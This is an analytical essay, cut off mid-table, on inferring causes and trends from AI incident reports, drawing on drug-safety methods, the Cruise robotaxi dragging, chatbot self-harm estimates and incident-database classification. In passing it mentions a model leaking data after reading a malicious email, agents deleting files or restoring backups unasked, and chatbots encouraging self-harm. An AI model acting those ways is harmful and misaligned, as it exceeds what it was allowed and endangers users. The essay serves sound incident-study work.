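Medicine usually ranks individual reports of side effects near the bottom of its hierarchy of evidence, but regulators rely on them heavily. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, which covers 1953 to 2013, finds that case reports were part of the evidence for 71% of the withdrawals. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* cites a review in which about two thirds of the US drug regulator's major safety actions in 2009 relied on spontaneous case reports. These figures don't show that regulators were right to rely on case reports, which have been the main source for far fewer withdrawals since 2000.

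Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, identify four kinds of report that can establish, alone, that a drug harmed a patient. This table gives a rough AI counterpart for each:

| Evidence | Medical example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The drug itself is in the damaged tissue | A urinary stone made almost entirely of the drug triamterene | The log contains the agent's command that deleted the files |
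| The place or pattern of the injury points to the drug | Ulcers in the mouth from aspirin applied there | The only damaged files are the ones an agent had just opened, and nobody else had access to them |
| A test reproduces the effect | Skin reacts to a drug under ultraviolet light, but not to the drug or the light alone | The same model leaks data when it reads a malicious email, but not when it reads a harmless one |
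| The infecting organism matches the product | A patient has the same bacterium as a contaminated batch | A made-up precedent in a court filing also appears, word for word, in the lawyer's chat history |

Each kind of evidence can mislead in a different way. If triamterene is only a small part of a stone, the stone may have formed for another reason and picked up the drug later. Similarly, an agent's command in a log proves little if a backup program had already deleted the files. The test in the third row needs many repetitions with an AI model, because a model can respond differently to the same email each time.

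In medicine, *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* rates a "positive re-challenge", in which a symptom goes away when a patient stops taking a drug and returns when they restart it, as one of the strongest types of evidence that the drug caused the symptom. If the symptom only goes away, the evidence is weaker, because the symptom might have gone away anyway. A company that turns off an AI feature and sees complaints stop has only this weaker evidence. It could get the stronger kind by turning the feature back on and checking whether the problem returns, preferably in a test where it can't hurt anyone.

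According to Aronson and Hauben, a definitive report is enough to confirm that a drug can cause an injury, but doctors need another study to find out how often it does. *From Product-Quality Complaints to Patient-Safety Triage* makes the same distinction. It uses striking cases of contamination to establish what could happen and how bad it would be, but not to estimate the risk of an ordinary complaint.

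### The Cruise collision

The Cruise case has unusually good evidence about one part of what happened and weaker evidence about the rest. Cruise commissioned an outside investigation, which produced a report by a law firm and a partly redacted technical analysis. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines. The car was empty, and the pedestrian was crossing against the signal:

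| Seconds from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk; the Cruise car is doing about 5.5 mph and speeding up |
| −4.8 | The car's software predicts paths for her and for a Nissan in the next lane that could collide, but doesn't consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
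| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph; the software wrongly identifies a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops, with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The car starts pulling over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the car, which is already pulling over |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip makes the car slow down gradually |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, with a tyre on her leg |

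Most of the dragging happened because the car mistook the collision for a side impact, after which Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over. The car's own data supports each step of this explanation and rules out the two most obvious alternatives. The technical analysis found no hardware or software failure, and the remote staff connected too late to have started the movement. A mapping error also contributed. A side camera showed the woman's lower legs throughout, which might have led the car to stop, but the software detected them only briefly and did not recognise them as part of a person.

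The cause of the first impact is less clear. The law firm's report says it would not have happened if the Nissan hadn't hit her. Koopman agrees but thinks this is only part of the explanation. The Cruise car more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, although California requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. It also could have missed her by braking the moment she re-entered its lane. It is uncertain whether a good human driver would have managed that. The technical analysis suggests a human couldn't have reacted so fast, though it says some drivers would have braked or swerved earlier. It is more definite about the second part of the accident, and says an attentive driver would have checked what the car had hit before driving on.

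Koopman recommends reading both documents as attempts to present Cruise favourably, because the company wanted to regain the trust of regulators and the public. The criticisms of the car in these documents are therefore more credible than the excuses for it.

The lesson also depends on how the event is described. Cruise's chief executive called it an "extremely rare event", and staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". If the event is "a car hits a pedestrian and throws her in front of a robotaxi", it is rare, and other companies have little to learn from it. If it is "a car moves after a collision without knowing where the injured person is", it could follow almost any collision with a pedestrian. The second description is better because it matches the mechanism in the robotaxi's data, and the Nissan had no effect on the pullover once the woman was under the robotaxi.

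Asking what would have happened otherwise helps to separate the causes. Without the wheel slip, the car might have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet. If it had waited for the remote staff, who saw her on the bonnet in the car's video, it probably wouldn't have dragged her at all. Koopman also argues that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact. The Tempe crash, in which the safety driver wasn't watching the road, is a reason to doubt the claim about the impact. The claim about the dragging is much more convincing, because even a distracted driver would have felt the car run somebody over.

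Cruise also had many earlier near misses to learn from. Firefighters and other emergency workers in San Francisco had complained for months about robotaxis getting in their way, and Koopman sees these complaints as ample warning that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early. In a shorter article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pullover in response to criticism that its cars blocked the road. The investigators' report doesn't give the reason. If he is right, Cruise took a sensible lesson from stranded cars, that they should clear the lane quickly, and applied it to collisions, where somebody might be lying under the car.

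### Do these cases call for a new definition of safety?

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) use the Cruise collision and about a dozen other types of incident to argue that the industry's definitions of safety are too narrow. ISO 26262, an international standard for vehicle electronics, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. It defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, harm as physical injury to people, and a hazard as a potential source of harm due to "malfunctioning behaviour". The standard therefore assumes that a car is safe if it works as designed and the design deals with every hazard engineers have identified.

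The dragging isn't a very strong argument for changing this. It fits ISO 26262 badly, because Cruise's engineers had designed the car to pull over. But a companion standard, ISO 21448, already covers harm from a car that works as designed but has an inadequate specification or can't perceive its surroundings well enough. Serious injury to a pedestrian is also the kind of harm that both standards are meant to prevent.

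Robotaxis blocking emergency vehicles are a better example of a lesson that applies to other systems. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 incidents of interference by robotaxis. Often a car had stopped because it couldn't handle a situation. Stopping is cautious if the only danger is a crash, but a stopped car can delay an ambulance for someone who may be several streets away. ISO 21448 is largely based on the assumption that harm comes from crashes. UL 4600, a newer standard for driverless vehicles, also counts damage to property and the environment, but lets the company building the safety case decide what "safe" means. A Waymo car reportedly obstructed an ambulance in Austin in 2026, so the problem wasn't limited to Cruise or to 2023.

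Koopman and Widen identify four things that the definitions neglect because human drivers used to handle them. A driverless car has to cope with situations that nobody listed in advance, notice when conditions exceed its abilities, avoid causing trouble for others on the road, and obey legal and ethical limits. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, compares the present standard to calling food "non-toxic", which is not the same as edible. Koopman and Widen propose to define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which a low overall risk is only one. For example, a technology that halved road deaths but doubled pedestrian deaths would do well on overall risk, but many people would still reject it, and a constraint on pedestrian deaths would give them grounds to do so.

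The core of this argument holds even though the cases were chosen for their outcomes, because one clear example that belongs in a definition is enough to show that the definition leaves something out. But whether the omission matters enough to rewrite the standards depends partly on how often robotaxis delay an ambulance and how much harm results. Koopman and Widen accept that nobody had definitively shown that any of the reported interference injured anyone.

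Whether a lesson applies to other systems also depends on who decides what the definition of safety includes. Koopman and Widen count an event as a safety issue if some of the people affected see it as one, and their list includes robotaxis attracting passengers away from buses, which are safer than cars. This effect is real, but the engineers who design a robotaxi can hardly be expected to fix it. A narrower reform might just add interference with emergency services to the harms that companies must assess. Koopman and Widen reject looser readings of the existing terms because companies will choose whichever reading is cheapest to comply with, but that objection doesn't apply to adding a specific harm to the text.

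Constraints can also conflict. One of their suggested rules is that a robotaxi should leave the travel lane whenever a fire truck with its siren on is nearby, regardless of the collision risk its software estimates. Fire trucks go to crashes, so taken literally, this rule could make a car drive off with a person trapped underneath. They offer it only as an example, and an exception would fix it. But the rule as written repeats the mistake Cruise may have made, which was to turn a lesson from blocked roads into a rule for every situation.

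Rules can also be too strict. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) warns that regulations which treat safety as the absence of all risk can leave developers unsure what the law requires, or keep the technology off the road. Koopman and Widen's scheme avoids this problem if its constraints limit risk rather than forbid it. They present their definitions as the start of a discussion. That fits the evidence, because the incidents show that the old definitions leave gaps but not that the new ones are the best way to fill them.

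### How to transfer a lesson

The following procedure reduces the chance of applying a lesson to a system it doesn't fit. For example, a company's AI agent might update a customer database and automatically restore the last backup if an update fails. The company's engineers want to know whether any lesson from the Cruise incident applies to their agent.

1. **Name the mechanism.** The description should leave out details that played no part in the harm, such as the make of the car, but keep every step that did. For the Cruise case it could be "after a failure, the system misdiagnosed what had happened and automatically took a recovery action that made the harm worse".
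2. **List the conditions that the mechanism needs.** For each one, ask whether the harm would still have occurred without it, and note the evidence.
3. **Check each condition in the other system.** A general resemblance isn't enough, and neither is a difference that has nothing to do with the mechanism.
4. **Look for similar systems that did not fail.** They may reveal a condition that is missing from the list, or show that the mechanism is wrong.

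The second and third steps might look like this:

| Condition | Evidence from Cruise | What to check in the database agent |
|---|---|---|
| The recovery action can do harm | Pulling over dragged the pedestrian | Does restoring a backup erase newer orders? |
| The diagnosis can be wrong | The software identified a side impact | Can a lost connection look like a failed update? |
| Nobody can intervene in time | The car moved 0.05 seconds after stopping | Does the agent ask a person before it restores? |
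| The system misses signs that it is making things worse | The software didn't recognise the legs in its camera image | Would the agent notice that orders were disappearing? |

If all four conditions hold, the company has good reason to make its agent ask before restoring a backup, even though a database is very different from a car. If restoring a backup creates a separate copy and erases nothing, the first condition fails and the lesson doesn't apply. A rival robotaxi that always stays put after hitting something couldn't fail this way either, even though it resembles Cruise's car much more than the database agent does.

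The fourth step guards against selection on the outcome. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, observe that case studies often rely on "background cases", which researchers bring in informally without studying them as cases, but it is better to search for them deliberately. Suppose the engineers find ten other agents that restore backups automatically and have never lost an order. If all ten save a copy of the current data first, the engineers have found a missing condition and a simple solution. If the ten seem no different from their own agent, the engineers should ask how many of those agents' updates have failed, because an agent that has never needed to restore anything provides no evidence that restoring is safe.

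For robotaxis, the natural comparison is with collisions after which a car pulled over and nobody was hurt. There may be many, and pulling over probably helped by clearing the road. These cases don't refute the mechanism, because nobody was under the car, but they do show a benefit that a new rule could reduce. Koopman recommends only a brief wait for remote staff after a collision, which would block the lane for a little longer. A single well-traced case is enough to justify that small delay. Putting a safety driver back in every robotaxi would be a far greater burden, so a company or regulator should want to know how often a car pulls over with someone underneath before requiring it.

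## What counts of incidents can and cannot show

To estimate how likely a robotaxi is to pull over with someone underneath after a collision, a regulator needs to know how many times this has happened and how many collisions could have ended that way. The second number is the exposure, meaning the amount of use in which a given harm could have occurred. Incident databases don't record exposure, and they contain only the harms that somebody reported.

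### Why a count can rise

The number of harms in a database depends on three quantities:

*reported harms = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms reported*

In this invented example, reports of harm from a chatbot double in a year while its users quadruple:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 200 |
| Users | 10 million | 40 million |
| Reports per million users | 10 | 5 |
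| Share of harms reported | 10% | 20% |
| True number of harms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True harms per million users | 100 | 25 |

Reported harms doubled from 100 to 200, but the number of users quadrupled, so reported harms per million users halved. If people also became twice as likely to report a harm, perhaps because of a famous lawsuit, true harms per million users fell by three quarters. If instead the share of harms reported fell from 20% to 5%, true harms rose from 500 to 4,000, and the number per million users doubled.

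The rate of harm also varies with the unit of exposure. If each user had twice as many conversations in the second year, harm per conversation fell further than harm per user. Which figure to use depends on the decision. An engineer checking a new safeguard probably wants harm per conversation, but an official planning services for victims needs total harm.

Driverless cars are one of the few cases with good data on both harm and exposure, because US companies must report certain crashes to the federal road safety agency. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, count 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that miles driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. The 2025 mileage is a rough estimate, scaled up from Waymo's announced mileage using the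 average of two figures for its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using only one of those figures would give a rate of about 4.4 or 7.5, both still below the 2024 rate. The fall doesn't prove that the software improved, because moving more driving to quieter roads would also reduce crashes per mile.

Mandatory reports also let researchers test whether a public database shows the right trend. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues borrowed the idea of epidemic phases and tried to infer from the AIID alone which phase driverless-car incidents were in. They then compared the result with California's mandatory reports. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.062, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison method may account for part of this low score. The paper explains that finding a phase requires a rate, but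 California's mileage data starts only in December 2020, so the earlier phases rely on raw counts. Still, the press covers driverless cars heavily, and the AIID is unlikely to track trends better for harms that get less attention.

### A framework for comparing two periods

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for estimating whether a harm is getting worse from whatever data is public. The analyst starts by writing a question with four parts, which they call SORT:

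| Part | Meaning | Example from their chatbot study |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and AI chatbots |
| Opportunity | What exposes the subject to the harm | The user seeks support about suicide or self-harm |
| Risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages suicide or self-harm, or fails to discourage it |
| Timeframe | The period | A calendar year |

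The question then takes the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" Writing it down makes the analyst decide what to count before looking at the numbers. Here the harm is a bad response, whatever the user does afterwards, so a count of suicides would not measure it. A question can also be too narrow. If the analyst asks only about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help, most relevant records will match only partly, because they involve adults or attempts. If there are many partial matches and few full ones, the question probably needs revising.

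Next, the analyst estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

1. An authoritative source gives the number directly, as the crash reports do for driverless cars.
2. No single source is complete, so the analyst combines several partial ones, such as a survey and a company's user figures.
3. Public data can't support even a rough estimate, so experts give a plausible range.
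4. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains.

Confidence in the result can't be higher than confidence in the weaker estimate. The crash rate above gets only medium confidence because the mileage belongs to the second tier.

Dividing harm by exposure gives harm per use, and the two trends together place the question in one of four "trajectories":

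| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Escalating: act urgently |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding: continue the current approach | Concentrating: protect the people still affected |

If the analyst can't determine one of the trends, the question is "unclassifiable". That result is still useful, because a regulator can see from it which data to demand.

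The labels describe only the direction of change, so a harm labeled Receding can still be enormous. If exposure triples while harm per use halves, the trajectory is Mitigating even though total harm rises by half. The method also compares only two totals, so it misses a sharp rise that reverses within a year.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends in incident counts are more reliable than the counts themselves because a constant bias cancels out. If a database catches 5% of harms in each of two years, the ratio between the years is right even though both counts are far too low. This holds only if the bias stays constant. Press interest in chatbots and suicide has probably changed a lot since the first lawsuits, so a news database is a poor source for the trend in suicides linked to chatbots.

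### The chatbot self-harm study

Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the AI Incident Database (AIID) for incidents that matched their question about suicide and self-harm, and estimate how many harms each record described. For 2024, it found two matching incidents, with two harms in total. For 2025, it found 12, with an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms.

The two records from 2024 each describe one person's suicide. Of the 12 from 2025, six describe individual cases and three describe safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to respond badly. The other three are "composite narratives", which describe patterns across many cases. One covers a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented characters. The remaining two, which account for almost the whole increase, cover an OpenAI statement about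 how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts and an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms.

The last of these is probably the AI Incident Database's *Incident 975*, which reports "at least 10,000 AI chatbots" that allegedly promote eating disorders, self-harm or the sexualisation of minors. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, the 10,000 figure comes from the research firm Graphika and counts characters advertised as sexualised minors. If this record supplied most of the lower bound of 10,014, that bound mainly counts chatbots rather than conversations, and Graphika counted those chatbots for a different harm.

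Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a "hard lower bound", since there can't be fewer harms than those already recorded. This holds only if the recorded incidents are the kind of harm being estimated. Their instructions for the software say to abstain if either year has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had two. They nevertheless describe the AIID figures as pointing in the same direction as their main estimate. It would be better to ignore the AIID figures.

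The automatic count from the OECD's monitor rose nearly tenfold, from 8 matches in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and composite narratives by hand, only four individual cases remained, one in 2024 and three in 2025.

For their main estimate, they used figures from OpenAI instead. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also published how often several of its models responded well in difficult conversations of this kind. From these and other sources, Mengesha and colleagues made the following estimates:

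- Weekly US users of all AI chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
- About 0.15% of them had a relevant conversation each week, in both years and on every platform.
- Chatbots responded badly in about 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

This gives an estimated 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, about 2.4 million of them with bad responses, and 12 million in 2025, about 4 million of them with bad responses. Total harm rose by a factor of about 1.7, but the share of conversations with a bad response fell from 60% to 33%. They classify the trajectory as Mitigating, with medium confidence, and conclude that chatbots became safer per use while doing more harm in total.

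The fall in harm per conversation comes entirely from OpenAI's own figures about its models. An error in the number of users would barely affect it, because harm and exposure would change by roughly the same proportion. If OpenAI's tests overstated how much its models had improved, the conclusion would be weaker. The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high because the tests used difficult conversations.

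The assumption that other chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT has a limited effect on the overall figure. ChatGPT's share of chatbot use fell to about 60% by the end of 2025. If it had held only that share all year and every other chatbot had still responded badly 60% of the time, the overall share of bad responses would have been 44%, still well below 60%. But an average can improve while things get worse for one group. Most of the well-known suicide cases involve teenagers, who are heavy users of character chatbots designed to agree with them. Mengesha and colleagues suggest studying teenagers or these platforms separately, which seems more urgent than refining the overall figure.

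They also calculated how uncertain the classification is. An uncertainty factor of 2 means that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. They chose a factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, drew many random values within that uncertainty, and classified each draw, treating changes of less than about 5% as flat. Of the draws, 58.6% were Mitigating, 31.6% Unclassifiable and 9.8% Escalating.

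With the study's inputs, roughly 82% of draws come out as Mitigating and 14% as Escalating, so on these assumptions the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation is over 80%. The 58.6% figure is lower because the method treats only the difference between the two shares, about 68%, as classifiable, and divides that between the two labels in proportion. This deliberate penalty for uncertainty about direction is defensible, but anyone who quotes the percentages should explain it.

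### When the method abstains

The method does not classify several other harms. For wrongful arrests due to facial recognition, the AIID had six matches in each of 2022 and 2024, but the estimated harm count rose from six to between 15 and 71. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two such arrests in each of those years. Exposure also lacks a good measure, because nobody has a full count of how often state and local police run face searches.

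Rates are especially hard to estimate for deliberate attacks. For deepfake investment scams, exposure would be the number of attempts, which is hard to count because scammers don't disclose failed attempts and most people who ignore a fake video never report it. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud of all kinds in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, but this increase doesn't show whether the average scam became more successful. Older surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, so a small change in people's willingness to complain could produce a large change in the count.

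Data from security companies has a different weakness, which is that counts can change when different organisations contribute. In Verizon's annual reports on data breaches, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 between two consecutive years, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to noise and to changes in which organisations gave Verizon data. They were right not to infer a trend from it. A company could have quoted the first pair of numbers to argue that AI-assisted attacks were declining, or the second to sell security software.

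### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

Counting incidents by type requires somebody to label them, and most AIID records lack detailed labels. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, part of a research initiative on AI risk, uses a language model to fill that gap. It covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original procedure. The model reads all the reports on an incident, summarises them, lists the harms and assigns a cause and a type of risk. In a separate step, it rates how severe each harm was, using only the list of harms because commentary in the news articles had led to mistakes. It also writes a short reason for each label, so a user who doubts one can see where the model went wrong.

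Mylius's spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from the one a human would have given. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful pilot study, in which two experts and eight models classified the same ten incidents. The experts then agreed on a joint answer for each incident, and the researchers compared the models' answers with it.

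The experts often disagreed at first. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31 on weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Several models matched or beat the experts' level of agreement on severity, cause and broad type of risk, but a model can match the experts on severity without being very reliable. The models did worst on the risk levels in the EU AI Act until the researchers rewrote the instructions. After that, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on everything.

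However, the researchers rewrote the instructions after looking at mistakes on the same ten incidents they used for the final score, so good results on those ten may not carry over to others. The sample is also so small that a model that classifies nine of the ten incidents correctly could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges these limits and plans a larger study, with some incidents set aside for testing.

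Checks of similar tools are somewhat larger but no more conclusive. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to record how companies and others responded to incidents in the AIAAIC repository. On 200 incidents, the model matched human labels 87% of the time for the type of response and 79% for who was responsible. Mengesha and colleagues found that their model agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, but they used only three or four raters for each of two questions.

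Another approach is to use several models and see where they disagree. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which compares a ranking of security risks with real incidents, had three models vote on 6,639 cases and marked the ones they didn't agree on. This is an easy way to find records that a human should check, though models with similar training data can agree on a wrong answer.

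### How to read the tracker's shares

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that about half of the incidents in the tracker were intentional and that only 2% happened before deployment. It warns that these figures are indicative and need further checking.

The model labeled as intentional half of the incidents that people submitted to the AIID and its editors accepted. That doesn't mean half of all harm from AI is deliberate. Scams are easier to notice than, say, loans that a program wrongly refuses, so databases probably contain a larger share of scams than of wrongful refusals.

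The figure of 2% does not show that developing and testing AI is safe, or that rules should apply only after release. Companies can keep internal accidents private, and many faults that developers find before release harm nobody and so never become incidents. The break-ins during tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta show that serious harm can happen before release.

Small shares are also sensitive to labelling errors. Two per cent of 1,600 incidents is 32. If the model wrongly gave the "pre-deployment" label to 1% of the other incidents, about half of those 32 would be mistakes. The same error rate would hardly affect the share of intentional incidents. Before using a small category, a researcher should read every record in it, which takes an afternoon for 32 incidents.

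Changes in a category's share of incidents need the same caution as changes in its count. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the proportion of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the proportion involving fraud, scams and manipulation rose. This could happen without AI systems becoming any more reliable. If a database records 100 malfunctions and 100 scams one year, and 100 malfunctions and 300 scams the next, malfunctions drop from 50% to 25% of incidents although their number hasn't changed.

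Shares can also change when the classifier or the set of incidents changes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* describes an earlier version of the tracker that put 35% of incidents in the EU's high-risk class. The current version puts 26% there. Anyone who quotes a share should therefore give the tracker's date and version.

### Estimating what both lists missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and tagging some, releasing them, and later catching more. The share of tagged fish in the later catch roughly equals the share of the lake's fish that they tagged. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) calls this capture–recapture and says researchers also use it to estimate how many faults remain in a large program.

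Two incident databases could take the place of the two catches. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that database A lists 400 incidents, database B lists 300, and 120 are in both. A contains 120 of B's 300 incidents, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 400 ÷ 0.4 = 1,000. In general:

*estimated total = size of A × size of B ÷ number in both*

The two databases together contain 400 + 300 − 120 = 580 different incidents, so about 420 would be missing from both.

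The calculation assumes that every incident is equally likely to get into a given database, and that being in A makes an incident no more likely to be in B. Two databases that rely on the same news break this assumption. Suppose there were 2,000 incidents, newspapers covered only 1,000 of them, and each database picked its incidents at random from the newspapers. The databases would share about 120 incidents, and the formula would again give 1,000. That is a good estimate of how many incidents were in the news, but it leaves out the 1,000 that newspapers didn't cover.

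Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and the OECD's monitor probably share many of their sources. Graphika's research seems to be one. It is the source of the 10,000 chatbots in incident 975, and the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spark Concerns Over Teen Safety and Mental Health* (2025) apparently draws on it too, along with a Texas mother's lawsuit against Character.AI. Overlap is also hard to count. The OECD record partly matches incident 975, so a researcher has to decide whether they are the same incident. If researchers failed to recognise 20 of the 120 shared incidents in the invented example, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,200. The estimate would also be too high if the databases specialised in different countries, because they would then share fewer incidents than chance would produce.

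Aviation researchers had a more extreme version of the problem. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) describes a plan to use capture–recapture to estimate how many accidents were missing from a combined dataset, by comparing it with two worldwide lists. The researchers dropped the plan because they had already copied both lists into the dataset, so they would have been comparing it with its own contents. They also decided against using a statistical model to correct for the overlap.

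For AI, a better pair might be a news database and a regulator's file of complaints, since many people complain without talking to a journalist. Even these wouldn't be fully independent, because both are likely to include a death and both may miss a small unfair charge. The estimate would therefore probably still be too low, and is best treated as a rough minimum.

### How the choice of database shapes a study

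Researchers often combine several databases to get more cases, but the largest one can determine the result. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, studied 1,331 incidents involving children:

| Source | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | 1,143 | 86% |
| AIAAIC | 141 | 11% |
| AIID | 47 | 4% |

The study's overall figures therefore mostly describe what the OECD's software found in the news. If sexualised images made up 60% of the AIID's records but 20% of the other two databases' records, the combined share would be about 21%, and readers could not tell from it that the AIID was different. Giving the results for each database separately would fix this. If the same harms are the most common in all three, the finding is less likely to depend on how one of them collects news, though all three could still share the biases of the press.

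The OECD's method affects the counts in other ways too. Jiao and colleagues removed duplicates, but they warn that databases may record related events separately and that one product can generate many incidents. They also report a sharp rise in incidents after 2022. Some of the rise is surely real, since tools for making fake nude images became widely available, but some could come from better automated collection or greater press interest. The study did not measure how many children used or were exposed to these systems, so it can't separate these explanations.

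Jiao and colleagues use "prevalence" to mean how often a harm appears in their collection, not how often it happens to children. Sexualisation is the most common specific harm to individual children in the collection, with 316 incidents, but they explicitly decline to conclude that it is more common in the world than emotional dependence on chatbots, which seldom makes the news.

Jiao and colleagues call their findings about the causes of incidents provisional. Two people independently coded a sample of 150 incidents, and their agreement was 0.73 for types of harm and 0.67 for what went wrong, both below the 0.80 usually required for firm conclusions. They attributed 779 incidents mainly to how people or organisations deployed and used the system, and 196 mainly to the model itself.

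These figures support the claim that testing models isn't enough to protect children, because many of the harms occurred in ways these tests don't cover. They don't show that testing matters less than other safeguards. When testing leads a developer to fix a model before a child uses it, there is usually no incident to count, so the better the tests work, the fewer model failures the databases will contain.

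## Changing a risk taxonomy to fit the incidents

Every count of incidents by type depends on the categories the coders could choose from. For example, MIT's taxonomy of AI harms has separate categories for misinformation and malicious use, and a deepfake of a politician could fit both. Counting only one category may miss deepfakes coded under the other. An incident is a misfit if it fits more than one category, fits none, or ends up among cases quite unlike it.

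The hard part of revising a taxonomy is telling whether an incident doesn't fit because the taxonomy is flawed or because the news reports about it were vague.

### How MIT built its taxonomies

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes how MIT researchers built two taxonomies by adapting older ones. They collected 1,612 risks from 65 published classifications, tried to place risks in an existing taxonomy, and changed it to make room for those that didn't fit. This is quicker than starting from nothing, but the researchers acknowledge that the existing taxonomy becomes a "lens" that affects how they see the risks.

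The domain taxonomy, which sorts hazards and harms, builds on a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks with six areas. The earlier taxonomy had no good place for AI systems that fail or have dangerous limitations, for attacks on AI systems, or for reckless competition and other failures of governance. The domain taxonomy adds a seventh domain, "AI system safety, failures & limitations", and new subdomains for the other risks.

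For the causal taxonomy, they started from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. After three rounds of coding and revising, the categories stopped changing. The result consists of three questions:

| Question | Answers | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human, AI or Other | Whose decision or action caused the risk |
| Intent | Intentional, Unintentional or Other | Whether it was an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal |
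| Timing | Pre-deployment, Post-deployment or Other | Whether it occurs before or after deployment |

The coders treated overlaps differently in the two taxonomies. In the causal taxonomy, they put a risk that fits two answers under "Other". In the domain taxonomy, they chose the most relevant category, even though many risks belong in several. Choosing one category keeps the totals simple but hides misfits, because the coder's second choice isn't recorded. Asking coders to write down their second choice solves this with little extra work.

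### Coding a sample

Slattery and colleagues coded risks from documents, but much the same procedure works for incidents:

1. Write down what the taxonomy is for, and keep a copy of the current version.
2. Draw a random sample of incidents, and set some of them aside for a final test.
3. Have two people code the rest without seeing each other's labels. They note the passage behind each label and any second choice.
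4. List the misfits, with the reason for each.
5. Sort the misfits into groups and decide whether each group calls for a new category, a split, a merger, a sharper definition or nothing.
6. Recode the sample with the new version, and repeat until it stops changing.
7. Test the result on the incidents set aside, then recode the older records.

Two people should code each incident because a single coder can apply an unclear definition consistently and never notice that it is unclear. One reviewer coded each risk in the MIT repository and discussed some with the team, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, a second person checked all 487 records but could see the first coder's labels, so the compilers rightly give no figure for agreement.

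Labels pass a review much more easily than they match independent coding. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort the risks in the MIT repository into the repository's seven domains, and its labels matched the human ones 83% of the time. They found that many mismatches weren't clear errors, because the risks fit more than one domain. But when they reviewed the model's labels in their own collection of risks, they considered fewer than 1% wrong. One likely reason for the difference is that a reviewer accepts any defensible label, while an independent coder may choose a different defensible one.

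Two coders can also agree perfectly when a category fits poorly, if both confidently put very different incidents in it. To find these cases, somebody has to read all the records in a category together and ask whether the same safeguards would have helped in most of them.

### Choosing a remedy

| What the coders find | Likely remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The facts are clear but no category fits | New category | Reckless competition between developers, in a taxonomy of language-model harms |
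| One category contains cases that need different safeguards | Split | A bug found in the lab and a break-in at another company, both "pre-deployment" |
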